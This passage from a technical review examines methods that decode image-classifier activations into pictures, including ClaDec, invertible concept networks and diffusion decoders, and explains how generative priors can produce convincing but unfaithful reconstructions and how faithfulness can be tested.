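Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) used the full list of probabilities in a related method, described in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They trained autoencoders to compress a network's activations into a small set of concept maps and then rebuild the activations. Because the decoder produced a layer of activations instead of a picture, they could put the rebuilt activations back into the network and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

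Their loss has a "shallow" part, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the original and rebuilt activations, and a "deep" part, which compares the network's final output before and after the replacement. If p is the original list of class probabilities and q is the list after the replacement, the deep loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) · ln[p(c) / q(c)],

summed over the classes c. It is zero if the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. Harradon and colleagues gave the deep loss far more weight than the shallow one. The decoder could then alter the activations slightly as long as the output stayed the same, and they argue that this freedom allows the autoencoder to learn more interpretable concepts. A third part of the loss encouraged sparse, smooth concept maps that are easier to view.

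ClaDec could use the same idea by replacing its classification loss with KL(C(X)‖C(X̂)), though Schneider and Vlachos did not test this. This loss would no longer reward the decoder for correcting the classifier's mistakes. However, the classifier's answer can change even when the divergence is small. If the original output is 60% shirt and 40% bag, changing it to 40% shirt and 60% bag reverses the answer but gives a divergence of only 0.08, while changing it to 90% shirt and 10% bag keeps the answer and gives 0.31. A researcher should therefore also report how often the classifier gives the reconstruction the same top class as the original.

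Harradon and colleagues had no principled way of choosing their weights either. They adjusted the weights by factors of 10 until the output seemed reasonable, which took one or two rounds per dataset. This is quick, but "reasonable" probably means that the concepts looked sensible to the researchers, and the concepts a network actually uses may not look sensible to people.

Both versions of the second term have another problem when the decoder receives only a subset of neurons. The classifier uses all of its neurons to process the reconstruction, so the term rewards details that excite neurons outside S. A decoder for ten neurons might learn to add whatever makes the other 502 respond as they would to a typical bag. A more direct approach would be to run the reconstruction through the classifier only as far as S and penalise the difference between S(X̂) and S(X). This is close to what Mahendran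 and Vedaldi minimised when searching for images. The published results for α do not include any subsets, so nobody knows how much the problem affects ClaDec's pictures.

### Similar pictures with different outputs

A reconstruction can look almost exactly like the original and still lead the network to a different answer. Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021) warn of this problem with their own method, the Decodable Neural Network (DecNN), in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*. Unlike ClaDec, DecNN trains the classifier and decoder together, so the classifier learns activations that the decoder can turn back into images.

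In the resulting pictures of correctly classified clothing, details such as logos and shoe straps disappeared in the later layers, and a tank top turned into an ordinary T-shirt. Misclassified images gradually came to look like the wrong class. Although these pictures look like good explanations, Wu and colleagues caution against reading them as evidence of what the network has learned, because the loss only rewards resemblance to the input. They suggest that future work could also require the reconstruction to receive the label f(x) that the network gives the original image.

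For example, suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 1,024 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If a decoder makes every pixel with a positive weight brighter by 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and every other pixel darker by 2, nobody will notice. The score rises by 1,024 × 2 × 0.01 = 20.48, and the squared error is 1,024 × 2² = 4,096. Changing a single pixel by 64 gives the same squared error, and therefore the same reconstruction loss, but moves the score by only 0.64.

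The warning applies most directly to ClaDec at α = 0, where the loss does not depend on the classifier's output for the reconstruction. Feeding each reconstruction back into the classifier is an easy check, but a different prediction does not always mean the reconstruction is unfaithful. The classifier was trained on sharp photographs, so it may misclassify a reconstruction just because it is blurry.

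Adding a term for the output makes disagreement rarer but creates the opposite risk. A decoder trained against a frozen classifier can learn to produce the desired output through faint patterns like the one in the calculation, while the visible picture shows something else. Wu and colleagues considered a similar possibility when they trained a network to ignore whether people in photographs were bald, using a second classifier to judge the decoded pictures. The decoder might have learned to produce pictures that this classifier misjudged while the network still used baldness. To check, they froze the network and trained a small linear classifier to detect baldness from its last hidden layer. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.11, compared with 0.38 for an ordinary network, so the information had become harder to extract. One could check ClaDec similarly by running the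 reconstructions through a second classifier trained separately on the original photographs. Patterns designed for one network often work less well on another, so a large gap between the two classifiers' outputs would suggest that the decoder relies on such patterns.

### The reference needs the same loss

Schneider and Vlachos train the reference autoencoder only to make its output resemble the input, whatever the value of α. The comparison is fair at α = 0 because both decoders are trained on the same objective. At α = 0.9, only ClaDec's decoder also learns what the classifier responds to. If ClaDec then produces a more typical handle than the reference, the cause may be either the activations or the additional loss term.

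The gain in evaluation accuracy is uncertain for the same reason. The classification loss might help any decoder draw clothes that are easier to tell apart, even one whose code comes from an ordinary encoder. A researcher can test this by freezing the trained reference encoder and training a new decoder on its code with the same α as ClaDec. If its evaluation accuracy also rises by about two points, the improvement came from the loss rather than from anything specific to the classifier's activations. The new decoder's pictures would also be the right ones to compare with ClaDec's.

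### How to choose α

The researcher should first decide how to scale the losses and which output the second term should preserve. If the aim is to explain what the classifier did, the term should preserve the network's own output. The values of α should then cover the range evenly in terms of the ratio α/(1 − α). Ratios of 0, 0.1, 1, 9, 99 and 999 correspond to α = 0, 0.09, 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and the values 0.09 and 0.5 would fill the gap between 0 and 0.9 in the published results. Five runs per value would mean training 30 decoders for a single set of neurons, so it may be sensible to start with one run per value and repeat only the most promising ones.

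A plot of reconstruction loss against evaluation accuracy shows where a small improvement in one starts to require a large sacrifice in the other. It helps to label each point with the share of reconstructions that receive the same top class as the original image. The plot can also reveal training failures. If every decoder minimized its combined loss, raising α would never lower the reconstruction loss or raise the classification loss on the training images. Otherwise, one decoder could lower its own combined loss by copying another. A clear violation means that at least one decoder needs more training.

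As with the choice of neurons, the researcher should fix a rule for choosing α in advance and apply it to separate images. One possible rule is to take the smallest α whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of the best. For the published figures, this rule gives 0.9 for both VGG and ResNet.

An explanation should show the decoder's pictures for the same image side by side at several values of α, including 0. If the handle of a bag keeps its shape at α = 0 and 0.5 but becomes standard at 0.9, the reader can tell that the standard handle comes from the added term and not from missing information in the activations. The caption should give the α of each picture, the scale of the losses, and whether the added term used true labels or the network's own output.

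## Sharper decoders and the detail they add

Another way to make an explanation easier to read is to use a *generative decoder*, which has already learned to produce realistic images. It returns a sharp picture even when S(X) leaves much of the image open, but it does this by filling in the missing detail, and readers can't tell from the picture which parts it added.

### An average or a guess

A decoder trained on squared error returns the average of all the images that fit S(X). An ideal generative decoder draws one of those images at random, with common images more likely than rare ones. The earlier handbag pixel is equally likely to be black or bright. The averaging decoder makes it grey, which gives an average squared error of 10,000. The generative decoder makes it either black or bright, and its average squared error is twice as large.

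The factor of two holds in general. If X′ is the picture that an ideal generative decoder draws, then

E‖X − X′‖² = 2 · E[Var(X | S(X))],

because X and X′ are two independent draws from the same set of matching images, and their variances add. A generative decoder therefore has a worse reconstruction loss than an averaging one even when it works perfectly.

A single sample also lacks the blur that shows which details the activations do not determine. Averaging many samples pixel by pixel brings the blurry picture back.

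### Translating activations into concepts

*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) introduces a network T that translates a list of activations z into groups of numbers called *factors*. Each factor stands for one concept, such as the colour of a digit, except for a residual factor that holds the remaining information. The translation is invertible, so it loses no information, and a researcher can change one factor and translate the result back into activations.

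T gets this property from simple steps that are easy to undo. In a typical one, the network splits its input into two halves, u and w, leaves u alone and replaces w with

w′ = w · exp(s(u)) + t(u),

where s and t are ordinary small networks. If u gives exp(s) = 2 and t = 1, then w = 3 becomes 7. Since u is unchanged, anyone can compute the same 2 and 1 again and recover (7 − 1) / 2 = 3. Shuffling the numbers between steps ensures that all of them eventually change.

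Training uses pairs of images that share a concept F, for instance two pictures of the digit 4 in different colours. Let aₖ and bₖ be the k-th factors of the two images. The loss for the pair is

Σₖ ‖aₖ‖² + Σₖ≠F ‖bₖ‖² + ‖b_F − σa_F‖² / (1 − σ²) − log|det T′(z_a)| − log|det T′(z_b)|.

The squared terms push each factor towards a standard bell curve, and the fraction is smaller when values are similar in factor F only. With σ = 0.9 and a_F = 2, the fraction is 0 when b_F = 1.8 and 1.8² / 0.19, or about 17, when b_F = 0. The determinants measure how much T stretches or shrinks the space around each point. Without them, T could lower the loss by shrinking every output towards zero.

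Esser and colleagues applied T to a classifier that recognised handwritten digits in random colours with about 97% accuracy. They varied one factor at a time, translated the result back into activations and ran the rest of the classifier on them. Its predictions changed with the digit factor but hardly at all with the colour factor. Because the experiment changes the network's activations, it gives evidence about which information the classifier uses.

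The sizes of the factors are harder to interpret. Of the classifier's 64 activations, the method assigned 22 dimensions to the digit and 11 to colour, compared with 12 and 19 for an autoencoder. The 11 dimensions may not mean that the classifier kept some colour information, because the sizes depend on exponentials of correlation scores, and an exponential is never zero. The published formula adds the correlations over all activations, but the reported sizes only make sense if the method averages them. In that case, a concept with no correlation would still receive about 11 dimensions here.

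The method also depends on which concepts vary together in the data. When Esser and colleagues moved face images along a direction for "beard", the apparent gender changed in three of the four examples they show, because beards and gender are strongly correlated in the photographs.

### Sampling what a layer ignores

T can only produce pictures if the explained network comes with its own decoder, as an autoencoder does. A classifier has none, and its activations lack much of the image. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, therefore model the missing part separately. Their method works as follows:

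1. Train an autoencoder on the images. Its code c = E(X) contains nearly everything about the image, including what the classifier discards.
2. Train an invertible network t that receives c together with the classifier's activations z and outputs v = t(c | z). The training makes v follow a standard bell curve whatever z is, so that v describes only what z leaves open.
3. To explain an image, keep its z, draw a random v and compute c′ = t⁻¹(v | z).
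4. Turn c′ into a picture with the autoencoder's decoder, and repeat with new values of v.

The classifier and the autoencoder stay fixed while t is trained. Details that z determines should stay the same across samples, while other details vary. The same autoencoder works for every layer and classifier, so comparisons are fairer than with ClaDec, which uses a different decoder for each layer.

Rombach and colleagues used this method on FaceNet, a face recognition network, drawing 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. The variation between samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Head pose varied more in deeper layers, which is desirable in a network that identifies people from any angle. The samples kept a person's glasses at every layer. To test whether glasses affect FaceNet's output, the researchers replaced single factors of a face, such as age, smile or glasses, with those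 of another person and measured how far the output moved. Gender and glasses had especially large effects, which suggests that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who put on glasses.

Separating v from z also makes it possible to change z while holding v fixed. Rombach and colleagues made a nearly invisible change to a photograph of a Siamese cat that caused a classifier to label it a mountain lion. They then combined the altered photograph's activations with the original's v and decoded several layers. Because v was the same, any change in the decoded pictures had to come from the activations. The cat gradually turned into a mountain lion in the pictures decoded from layers closer to the output. The same technique could be applied to the handbag that a classifier mistakes for a shirt.

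Their measurements of image quality show that a decoded picture's realism is a poor guide to how much of the image a layer retains. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is lower for more realistic sets. For pictures decoded from AlexNet, FID rose only from 23.6 at the fifth convolutional layer to 27.4 at the output. With an earlier generative decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox, which returns a single picture for each input, it rose from 25.2 to 352.6. The output carries far less of the image than the convolutional layer, but the sampler's pictures look almost as realistic because it fills in the additional missing detail.

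### A diffusion decoder

A *diffusion model* produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained one that uses a network's activations at each step. A small layer compresses the activations, from 2,048 numbers to 512 for a ResNet50, and the compressed values adjust the scale and offset of the signals in every block of the diffusion model. Training requires images and their activations but no labels, and each representation needs its own model.

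To check that the pictures fit the activations, Bordes and colleagues fed each picture back into the explained network and searched 50,000 images for the one with the most similar activations. For four networks trained without labels, the original image was almost always the closest, with average ranks between 1.00 and 1.16. For a network trained to classify, the average rank was 5.65, perhaps because such a network gives very similar activations to images of the same class. The check cannot detect invented details that the network ignores, since every plausible completion of S(X) passes.

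The networks trained without labels had learned to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, such as a cropped or grey version. Samples from the main network, or *backbone*, still preserved the object's scale, the background colours and whether the photograph was grey, although researchers had often assumed that the activations of such networks ignore these changes. Samples from the *projector*, a small network that sits on top of the backbone during training and that users usually discard afterwards, varied much more. Consistent with this, simple classifiers were 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate when trained on backbone activations than on projector activations.

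One of their experiments comes close to decoding a chosen subset. Starting from a photograph of a dog in clothes, they found the activations that were most often non-zero among its nearest neighbours and set them to zero. The samples then showed various clothes and no dog. When they replaced those activations with values from a dog without clothes, the samples showed that dog in new outfits. The remaining activations apparently encode the clothing. However, as in the experiments of Dosovitskiy and Brox, part of the result may come from giving the decoder an unfamiliar input.

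### Counting what stays the same

Both sampling methods treat details that stay constant across samples as coming from S, and details that vary as coming from the prior. This rule needs a comparison, because the prior can also keep a detail constant. For example, every picture in Fashion-MNIST has a black background, so a good generative decoder will draw one whatever the neurons' activations are.

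Suppose a researcher trains a generative decoder on ten neurons of the clothing classifier and draws 20 pictures from the activations of one short-handled handbag. For comparison, the researcher draws one picture from the activations of each of 20 other bags and 20 random items of clothing. The counts might be as follows.

| Detail | This bag, 20 draws | 20 other bags | 20 random items | Likely source |
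|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black background | 20 | 20 | 20 | prior |
| Outline of a bag | 20 | 20 | 2 | class information in S |
| Handle | 19 | 17 | 2 | class information in S, completed by the prior |
| Short handle | 18 | 5 | 1 | information in S beyond the class |
| Buckle | 8 | 7 | 1 | prior |

The comparison shows that the short handle is the only detail specific to this bag. The background is no evidence at all, although from the 20 draws alone it would seem to be the best-supported detail, along with the outline. The buckle appears in 8 of the 20 pictures because about that share of bags have one. Someone who saw only one of those 8 would have no reason to doubt the buckle.

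Even the short handle has two possible explanations. The neurons may respond to the handle itself, or to a squat shape that usually goes with a short handle, in which case the decoder's prior adds the handle. To find out, the researcher can decode the neurons' responses to squat bags with long handles. If the handles still come out short, the decoder is adding them based on the shape.

More draws also give stronger evidence that a detail is constant. If the decoder includes a detail with probability p, the detail appears in all n draws with probability pⁿ. When a detail appears in 20 of 20 draws, we can rule out values of p below about 0.86 at the 5% significance level, but when it appears in 3 of 3, we can only rule out values below about 0.37. Bordes and colleagues show three samples per image in their test of altered copies, which is enough to illustrate a pattern but too few to establish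 that a detail is constant.

Variation among the draws is not conclusive either, because a decoder may fail to use information that S contains. A decoder can also make the opposite error and always draw the same completion, which makes open details look fixed. One check is to compare the draws with the earlier overlay. If 70% of the images with certain activations are sneakers and 30% are trousers, about 14 of 20 draws should show sneakers and 6 trousers. Twenty sneakers would mean that the decoder's range is too narrow.

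### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

The clearest evidence that a strong prior can mislead comes from human brain scans. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) re-examined two methods that reconstruct the photograph a person is looking at. Both methods translate the scan into features of CLIP, a model that relates images to captions, and then use a diffusion model to generate a picture from those features. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which they were developed, one method captured most of the layout and content of the photographs, and the other captured at least the content.

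Shirakawa and colleagues then destroyed the information in the test scans by shuffling the values of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, across the images. They generated five pictures per image and kept the one most similar to the original, as the developers of one method had done when presenting results. Some of the pictures were still convincing.

The narrow range of the photographs helps explain this. Their caption features fell into only about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, aeroplanes or tennis, and the same clusters appeared in the training and test images. If a decoder picked at random from 40 equally common clusters, five attempts would include the right one with probability 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12%. Over 1,000 test images, it would appear to succeed about 120 times without any information from the brain.

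Further tests supported the same conclusion. On another dataset, whose training images excluded the test categories, both methods produced realistic but wrong pictures, even for plain geometric shapes. An older method that used features from an ordinary image classifier worked on both datasets. Shirakawa and colleagues also removed one cluster at a time from the training data. In many cases, the translated CLIP features then never matched the missing cluster. Yet the same features often did better than chance when the test was only to choose between the true image and one other.

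They trace the failure to the translation step. With linear regression, the predicted features for a new scan are

ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ,

where the yᵢ are the features of the training images and the weights mᵢ depend on the scan. The prediction is always a mixture of training features, so it cannot leave the space they span. If they form a few tight clusters, that space is small in practice. The diffusion model then turns a vague mixture into a sharp photograph.

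The generator also had limits. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave it the true features of the target images instead of features decoded from brain activity, its output matched the targets in meaning but not in appearance. This *recovery check* serves the same purpose as the reference autoencoder.

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), who also co-wrote the brain study, express the problem as the probability that a genuine reconstruction passes a test divided by the probability that a spurious one does. In their illustration, 95% of genuine and 90% of spurious reconstructions look realistic, so the ratio is 1.06 and realism is almost worthless as evidence. If the test is to pick the right photograph out of 100, and genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, the ratio is 90. The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any generative decoder.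 Making a picture sharper cannot add information about the input that S(X) lacks, but choosing the best of several pictures by comparing them with the original can, because the comparison uses information that never passed through S.

Brain scans are noisy and scarce, whereas a researcher can record a network's activations exactly and for any number of images, so a decoder for a whole layer should be less prone to this failure. A decoder for ten neurons is more prone to it, because the less information S carries, the more the prior has to supply. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of reconstructing mental images from brain activity, describes the extreme case, in which the output drifts towards a typical picture of the inferred class as the signal fades, but still looks convincing. The review recommends running the decoder without a signal as a control. For a chosen subset, this means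 shuffling each neuron's activations across images and counting how often the pictures still look right.

### Perceptual distance and pixel accuracy

Whether a generative or an averaging decoder scores better can depend on the measure. In *STSBENCH*, Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared several decoders on recordings from monkey brains. Most of their own data come from motion-sensitive areas of the dorsal visual pathway. Their recordings from area V4, which responds to shape and colour, come from another collection. They measured pixel accuracy in decibels (higher is better, and a gain of 3 halves the squared error) and *perceptual distance*, which compares the images' features in a trained network (lower is better).

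| Picture compared with the original | V4, pixel accuracy | V4, perceptual distance | Dorsal areas, pixel accuracy | Dorsal areas, perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all images | 12.2 | 0.912 | 11.3 | 0.873 |
| Other test images | 9.3 | 0.690 | 9.8 | 0.751 |
| Linear decoder | 13.3 | 0.920 | 14.8 | 0.820 |
| Convolutional decoder | 12.8 | 0.954 | 11.5 | 0.838 |
| Diffusion decoder | 10.6 | 0.589 | 14.2 | 0.668 |

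For V4, the diffusion decoder is far better than the convolutional one on perceptual distance (0.589 against 0.954) but worse on pixel accuracy (10.6 against 12.8 decibels). Unrelated photographs from the test set score 0.690 on perceptual distance, which is also much better than the convolutional decoder. Any real photograph would therefore have about 0.264 of the diffusion decoder's 0.365 advantage, and only the remaining 0.101 shows that the decoder draws on the recordings. Low resolution may also have hurt the convolutional decoder, whose images were 32 by 32 pixels, against 256 by 256 for the diffusion decoder.

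The diffusion decoder's pixel result is also better than it looks. An ideal generative decoder has twice the squared error of an ideal averaging one, a loss of 3 decibels, and the observed gap was only 2.2 decibels. The diffusion decoder did worse than the average image, which uses no recordings, but it beat a random photograph, the fairer comparison, by 1.3 decibels. In the dorsal areas, it was better than the convolutional decoder on both measures, so a generative decoder can beat a weak competitor on pixel accuracy, though the linear decoder was still the most accurate there.

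A prior can also describe the neurons instead of typical photographs. *MEIcoder* (Sobotka, Baroni and Antolík, 2025) decodes recordings from the visual cortex of mice using each neuron's most exciting input, the image that activation maximization finds for it. On one dataset of 8,587 neurons, the pixel correlation between original and reconstruction was 0.68, against 0.56 for MindEye2, which relies on large pretrained image generators and produced fairly sharp pictures with details in the wrong places. On a second dataset, a plain convolutional decoder had the highest pixel correlation, 0.54 against 0.50 for MEIcoder, although MEIcoder led on the other measures. Most exciting inputs are easy to compute for an artificial network, so ClaDec's decoder could use them in the same way.

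### Decoders for recent vision encoders

Many current systems rely on large pretrained *vision encoders*, which turn an image into features for other models to use. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) reconstructs images from the features of two such encoders, SigLIP (a variant of CLIP) and SigLIP2, at four resolutions from 224 to 512 pixels a side.

Its most informative experiment concerns colour. When a photograph's red and blue channels are swapped before encoding, the decoded picture has swapped colours. Applying a fixed rotation to the original photograph's features before decoding gives almost the same picture. Like the channel swap, the rotation is its own inverse. The colour result is stronger evidence than a single good reconstruction, because the rotation predicts how the picture should change. It also suggests that the encoder represents colour in a simple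 form spread across many features, so a small subset of neurons might not isolate it.

The numerical evaluation is less independent. It encodes the original and the reconstruction with either CLIP or SigLIP2 and compares their features. When SigLIP2 is used to score reconstructions made from its own features, a high score shows mainly that the decoder preserved what SigLIP2 responds to. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a cautionary result from brain decoding, in which pictures built from CLIP features scored about 75% in two-way comparisons based on CLIP, while their pixel correlation was close to chance.

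*Readout Representation* inverts the encoders DINOv2 and CLIP without a decoder trained on other images. It optimises an untrained image network for each picture, so the only prior is that network's tendency to produce smooth, natural-looking patterns. For CLIP, the results were unstable and often a single uniform colour. Such a result doesn't show that CLIP lacks information about the image, but it is obviously a failed reconstruction. A diffusion decoder would probably have produced a realistic photograph instead, making the failure harder to notice.

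## Testing whether the explanation is faithful and understood

A decoder can produce a convincing picture from very little information, so looking at reconstructions is not enough to tell whether they are faithful. Schneider and Vlachos tested their reconstructions by training new classifiers on them, covering parts of the input, and asking people to describe what they saw. These tests can expose a bad explanation, but they do not change individual neurons inside the classifier being explained, so they cannot show directly whether it uses what appears in the pictures.

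### Training a new classifier on the pictures

Schneider and Vlachos train one evaluation classifier on ClaDec's pictures and another, with the same architecture, on the reference autoencoder's. Their measure of faithfulness is the difference in accuracy on new images:

ΔAcc = Acc(ClaDec's pictures) − Acc(reference's pictures).

They reason that an explanation of a good classifier should help with the classifier's task. The reference's pictures are closer to the originals, so if ClaDec's pictures still give higher accuracy, those pictures probably show the class in a form that is easier to learn. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with layers counted backwards from the output as before.

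| Layer | VGG, Fashion-MNIST | VGG, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.1 | −5 | −0.6 | −12 |
| −2 | −0.3 | +5 | +0.9 | +7 |
| −3 | +0.2 | +6 | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| −4 | +0.8 | +7 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| −5 | +1.2 | +6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

ClaDec's pictures usually did better than the reference's, sometimes despite a much higher reconstruction loss. At ResNet's second-to-last layer on CIFAR-100, ClaDec's loss was nearly 30 times the reference's, but its pictures gave 60.2% accuracy, compared with 53.2% for the reference's.

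At the last layer, ClaDec did worse in all four columns. For ResNet on CIFAR-100, its pictures scored 38.9% and the reference's scored 50.8%. Schneider and Vlachos point out that this layer has few dimensions and its reconstructions are often blurry or very unlike the original. But a faithful picture can also lower the score. If the classifier misclassifies a bag as a shirt, a picture decoded from its class scores should look like a shirt, and an evaluation classifier that labels it a shirt is marked wrong. The CIFAR-100 classifiers make many such mistakes, while the reference's encoder was never trained to classify, so it cannot pass them on.

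The result also depends on how good the reference is. In their conference paper, Schneider and Vlachos used a smaller network, VGG-5, and found a difference of +6 points at the last layer on Fashion-MNIST, with 89% for ClaDec and 83% for the reference. The journal version has 90.5% and 91.7%. ClaDec's accuracy rose by 1.5 points and the reference's by almost 9, so the sign changed mainly because the reference improved. (The two versions also trained their classifiers with different optimisers, so the size of the network may not be the reason.)

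Most importantly, the test measures how useful the pictures are for the task, not how well they agree with the network. The untrained classifier described earlier was right only 10% of the time, yet a new classifier trained on its pictures reached 85%. Two classifiers can also disagree even when they are equally accurate. Suppose the explained network and the evaluation classifier each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong. They agree on every image if they make the same mistakes, but on only 800 if their mistakes fall on different images.

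A researcher can measure agreement directly by training the evaluation classifier to predict the network's own answers, then reporting the result separately for images the network gets wrong. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the classifier and the network rely on the same details, since one might recognise bags by their handles and the other by their squat shape.

### Covering parts of the input

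If a classifier ignores part of an image, covering that part should hardly change the classifier's activations or the picture decoded from them. Schneider and Vlachos based a relevance score on this idea and compared it with Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a layer by how strongly they affect the class score, sums them and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image.

They covered each image with a grey square of 12 by 12 pixels, about 14% of the area, in 16 different positions. The grey was the average pixel value of the training data. For a square O, ClaDec's relevance score is

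R(O) = Σ (X̂ᵢ′ − X̂ᵢ)², summed over the pixels i in O,

where X̂ is the reconstruction of the original image and X̂′ is the reconstruction of the covered one. For Grad-CAM, they added up the heatmap values inside the square. They then measured the explained classifier's accuracy twice, with the least relevant square of each image covered and with the most relevant one covered. A good method should produce a large gap between the two accuracies, while choosing squares at random would produce none. Each cell gives the gap in percentage points for ClaDec and then for Grad-CAM.

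| Network and layer | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, −1 | 12.4 / 0.0 | 12.2 / 0.0 | 22.1 / 0.0 |
| VGG, −3 | 13.5 / 0.4 | 8.8 / 2.3 | 23.4 / 0.0 |
| VGG, −5 | 6.4 / 3.6 | 4.2 / 5.0 | 22.7 / 8.9 |
| ResNet, −1 | 10.0 / 3.7 | 14.3 / 15.2 | 32.9 / 2.3 |
| ResNet, −3 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 10.5 | 25.1 / 28.6 |
| ResNet, −5 | 0.6 / 0.1 | −1.3 / 1.5 | 26.4 / 0.1 |

(The published tables label the colour photographs CIFAR-10, but the description of the experiment says CIFAR-100, and the low accuracies fit CIFAR-100 better.)

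ClaDec has the larger gap in 12 of the 18 cells, but Grad-CAM is at a disadvantage in some of them. VGG's last layer has only one spatial position, so Grad-CAM gives every pixel the same score. All 16 squares then tie, and the "most" and "least" relevant squares are both chosen at random. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 85.9% in both cases. At the third-last layer, Grad-CAM stretches a 2 by 2 grid over 32 by 32 pixels, which is hardly better. ResNet keeps a 4 by 4 grid until just before its final layer, and there Grad-CAM is competitive on CIFAR-100.

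A fairer comparison uses the best of the three layers for each method. ClaDec then does better on five of the six combinations of network and dataset, for example by 13.5 to 3.6 for VGG on Fashion-MNIST. The exception is ResNet on CIFAR-100, where ClaDec trails by 14.3 to 15.2. ClaDec's lead for ResNet on MNIST may be due to chance, because those results vary so much between runs.

ClaDec does worst in the earlier layers of ResNet because these layers preserve so much of the image that the decoder reproduces the grey square. R(O) then measures how much the covered pixels differed from grey. If the grey has brightness 120, a white background pixel of 250 contributes 130² = 16,900 and an object pixel of 100 contributes 20² = 400, so the background seems 42 times as relevant as the object. Schneider and Vlachos saw this with photographs of a mouse and a woman, where the white background scored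 highest.

R(O) can also miss changes near the output. Covering part of a shoe could change the whole reconstruction at the last layer, but R(O) counts only the changes inside the square. Adding up the changes *outside* the square might work better at both ends of the network, because a decoder that just copied the covered image would score zero. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The squares can also mislead the classifier. On MNIST, as Schneider and Vlachos note, a grey square in the background may look like a 0 or part of an 8, so accuracy may fall because of what the square adds rather than what it hides. The test shows whether the pictures respond to the right places, but not whether a viewer would correctly infer what the classifier detects there. The test is even weaker for a subset S. A square changes activations throughout the network, so we can't attribute a loss of accuracy to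 the neurons in S.

### What people saw in the pictures

Schneider and Vlachos tested whether non-experts could make sense of the pictures by recruiting 59 people online, 54 of whom did not know what a convolutional network was. Each participant compared five clothing images with ClaDec's reconstructions from VGG's second-to-last layer and described in their own words what the AI had kept and changed. The researchers then sorted the 295 answers, which covered 100 pairs of images, by the concepts participants mentioned.

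| Concept | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Overall shape | 66% |
| A specific feature | 40% |
| Grey tone or colour | 29% |
| Texture or pattern | 24% |
| Brand name or logo | 15% |
| Shading | 10% |
| Design | 8% |
| Blur or sharpness | 5% |
| Orientation | 3% |

Image artefacts, contrast, depth and symmetry were each mentioned in about 1% of the answers. Over 90% of the comments on shape said the AI had preserved it. About 2% of the answers said the reconstruction had started to look like another class. For example, a sweater that had lost its pattern and zipper now looked like a shirt.

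Schneider and Vlachos judged 98% of the answers valid, meaning that they described clearly visible differences. This is good evidence that people can compare two pictures, but weak evidence that they understand the classifier. Participants would probably score about as well comparing a photograph with a blurred copy that had nothing to do with a neural network.

The instructions may also have influenced the answers. They mentioned overall shape, texture and grey tone, which cover three of the four most common concepts in the table. They also presented the reconstruction as the image seen through an AI classifier, and participants never saw the reference's picture, so they couldn't tell whether blur came from the decoder or the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos chose a case where the reference was close to the original, which only reduces this problem. All the pictures came from a whole layer,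 so the study doesn't show how people read the faint overlays that small subsets produce.

A stricter study would ask participants to predict something about the network, such as the label it gave each image. Someone who always guessed the true class would be right about 90% of the time, because that is the classifier's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. Half the images should therefore be ones that the classifier gets wrong, and a control group should see only the original images. The explanation helps if the people who see it predict better than the control group.

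Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) ran a prediction test of this kind in *From Activation to Intervention*, with a language model in place of the participants. They studied features that sparse autoencoders had found in vision encoders. For each of 1,000 features, the language model was given an explanation and five pairs of new images, and had to choose which image in each pair activated the feature more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For bird photographs and the encoder DINOv3, accuracy was 62.8% with a text description and 66.3% with examples of images that activated the feature strongly. Adding images with low activation raised this to 73.0%, and adding decoded pictures of the feature turned down and up raised it to 74.8%.

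The decoded pictures improved on the example images in seven of eight settings, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The low-activation images helped much more in most settings and require no decoder, so it makes sense to include them in any explanation of a subset.

Prediction tests also need a score that penalises descriptions for being too broad or too narrow. *Recall* is the share of the images activating a neuron that fit its description, and *precision* is the share of the images fitting the description that activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. "Animal" has perfect recall because every pet is an animal, so recall doesn't penalise it for being too broad. "Dog" has perfect precision but is too narrow. One score that penalises both mistakes is the number of images that fit the description and activate the neuron,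 divided by the number that do either.

### Changing the activations in S

Someone may correctly predict when a group of neurons is active without knowing whether the network uses that group. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, adds that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest. For example, a word's frequency can indicate its part of speech.

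An *intervention* tests use directly by replacing the activations in S, either with their averages or, for a more specific test, with those from another image. Suppose a decoder suggests that ten neurons encode a bag's handle. The classifier's score for "bag" is 8 for a bag with a handle and 5 for a similar bag without one. The researcher copies the ten activations from the second bag into the network's run on the first, and the score falls to 6. The ten neurons then account for

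(8 − 6) / (8 − 5) = 67%

of the difference. If random groups of ten account for nearly as much, the chosen neurons are nothing special. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) describes a similar control for a model that answers questions about diagrams. It replaces activations from which a probe can read a property with their average, then compares the damage with that from replacing activations at random positions.

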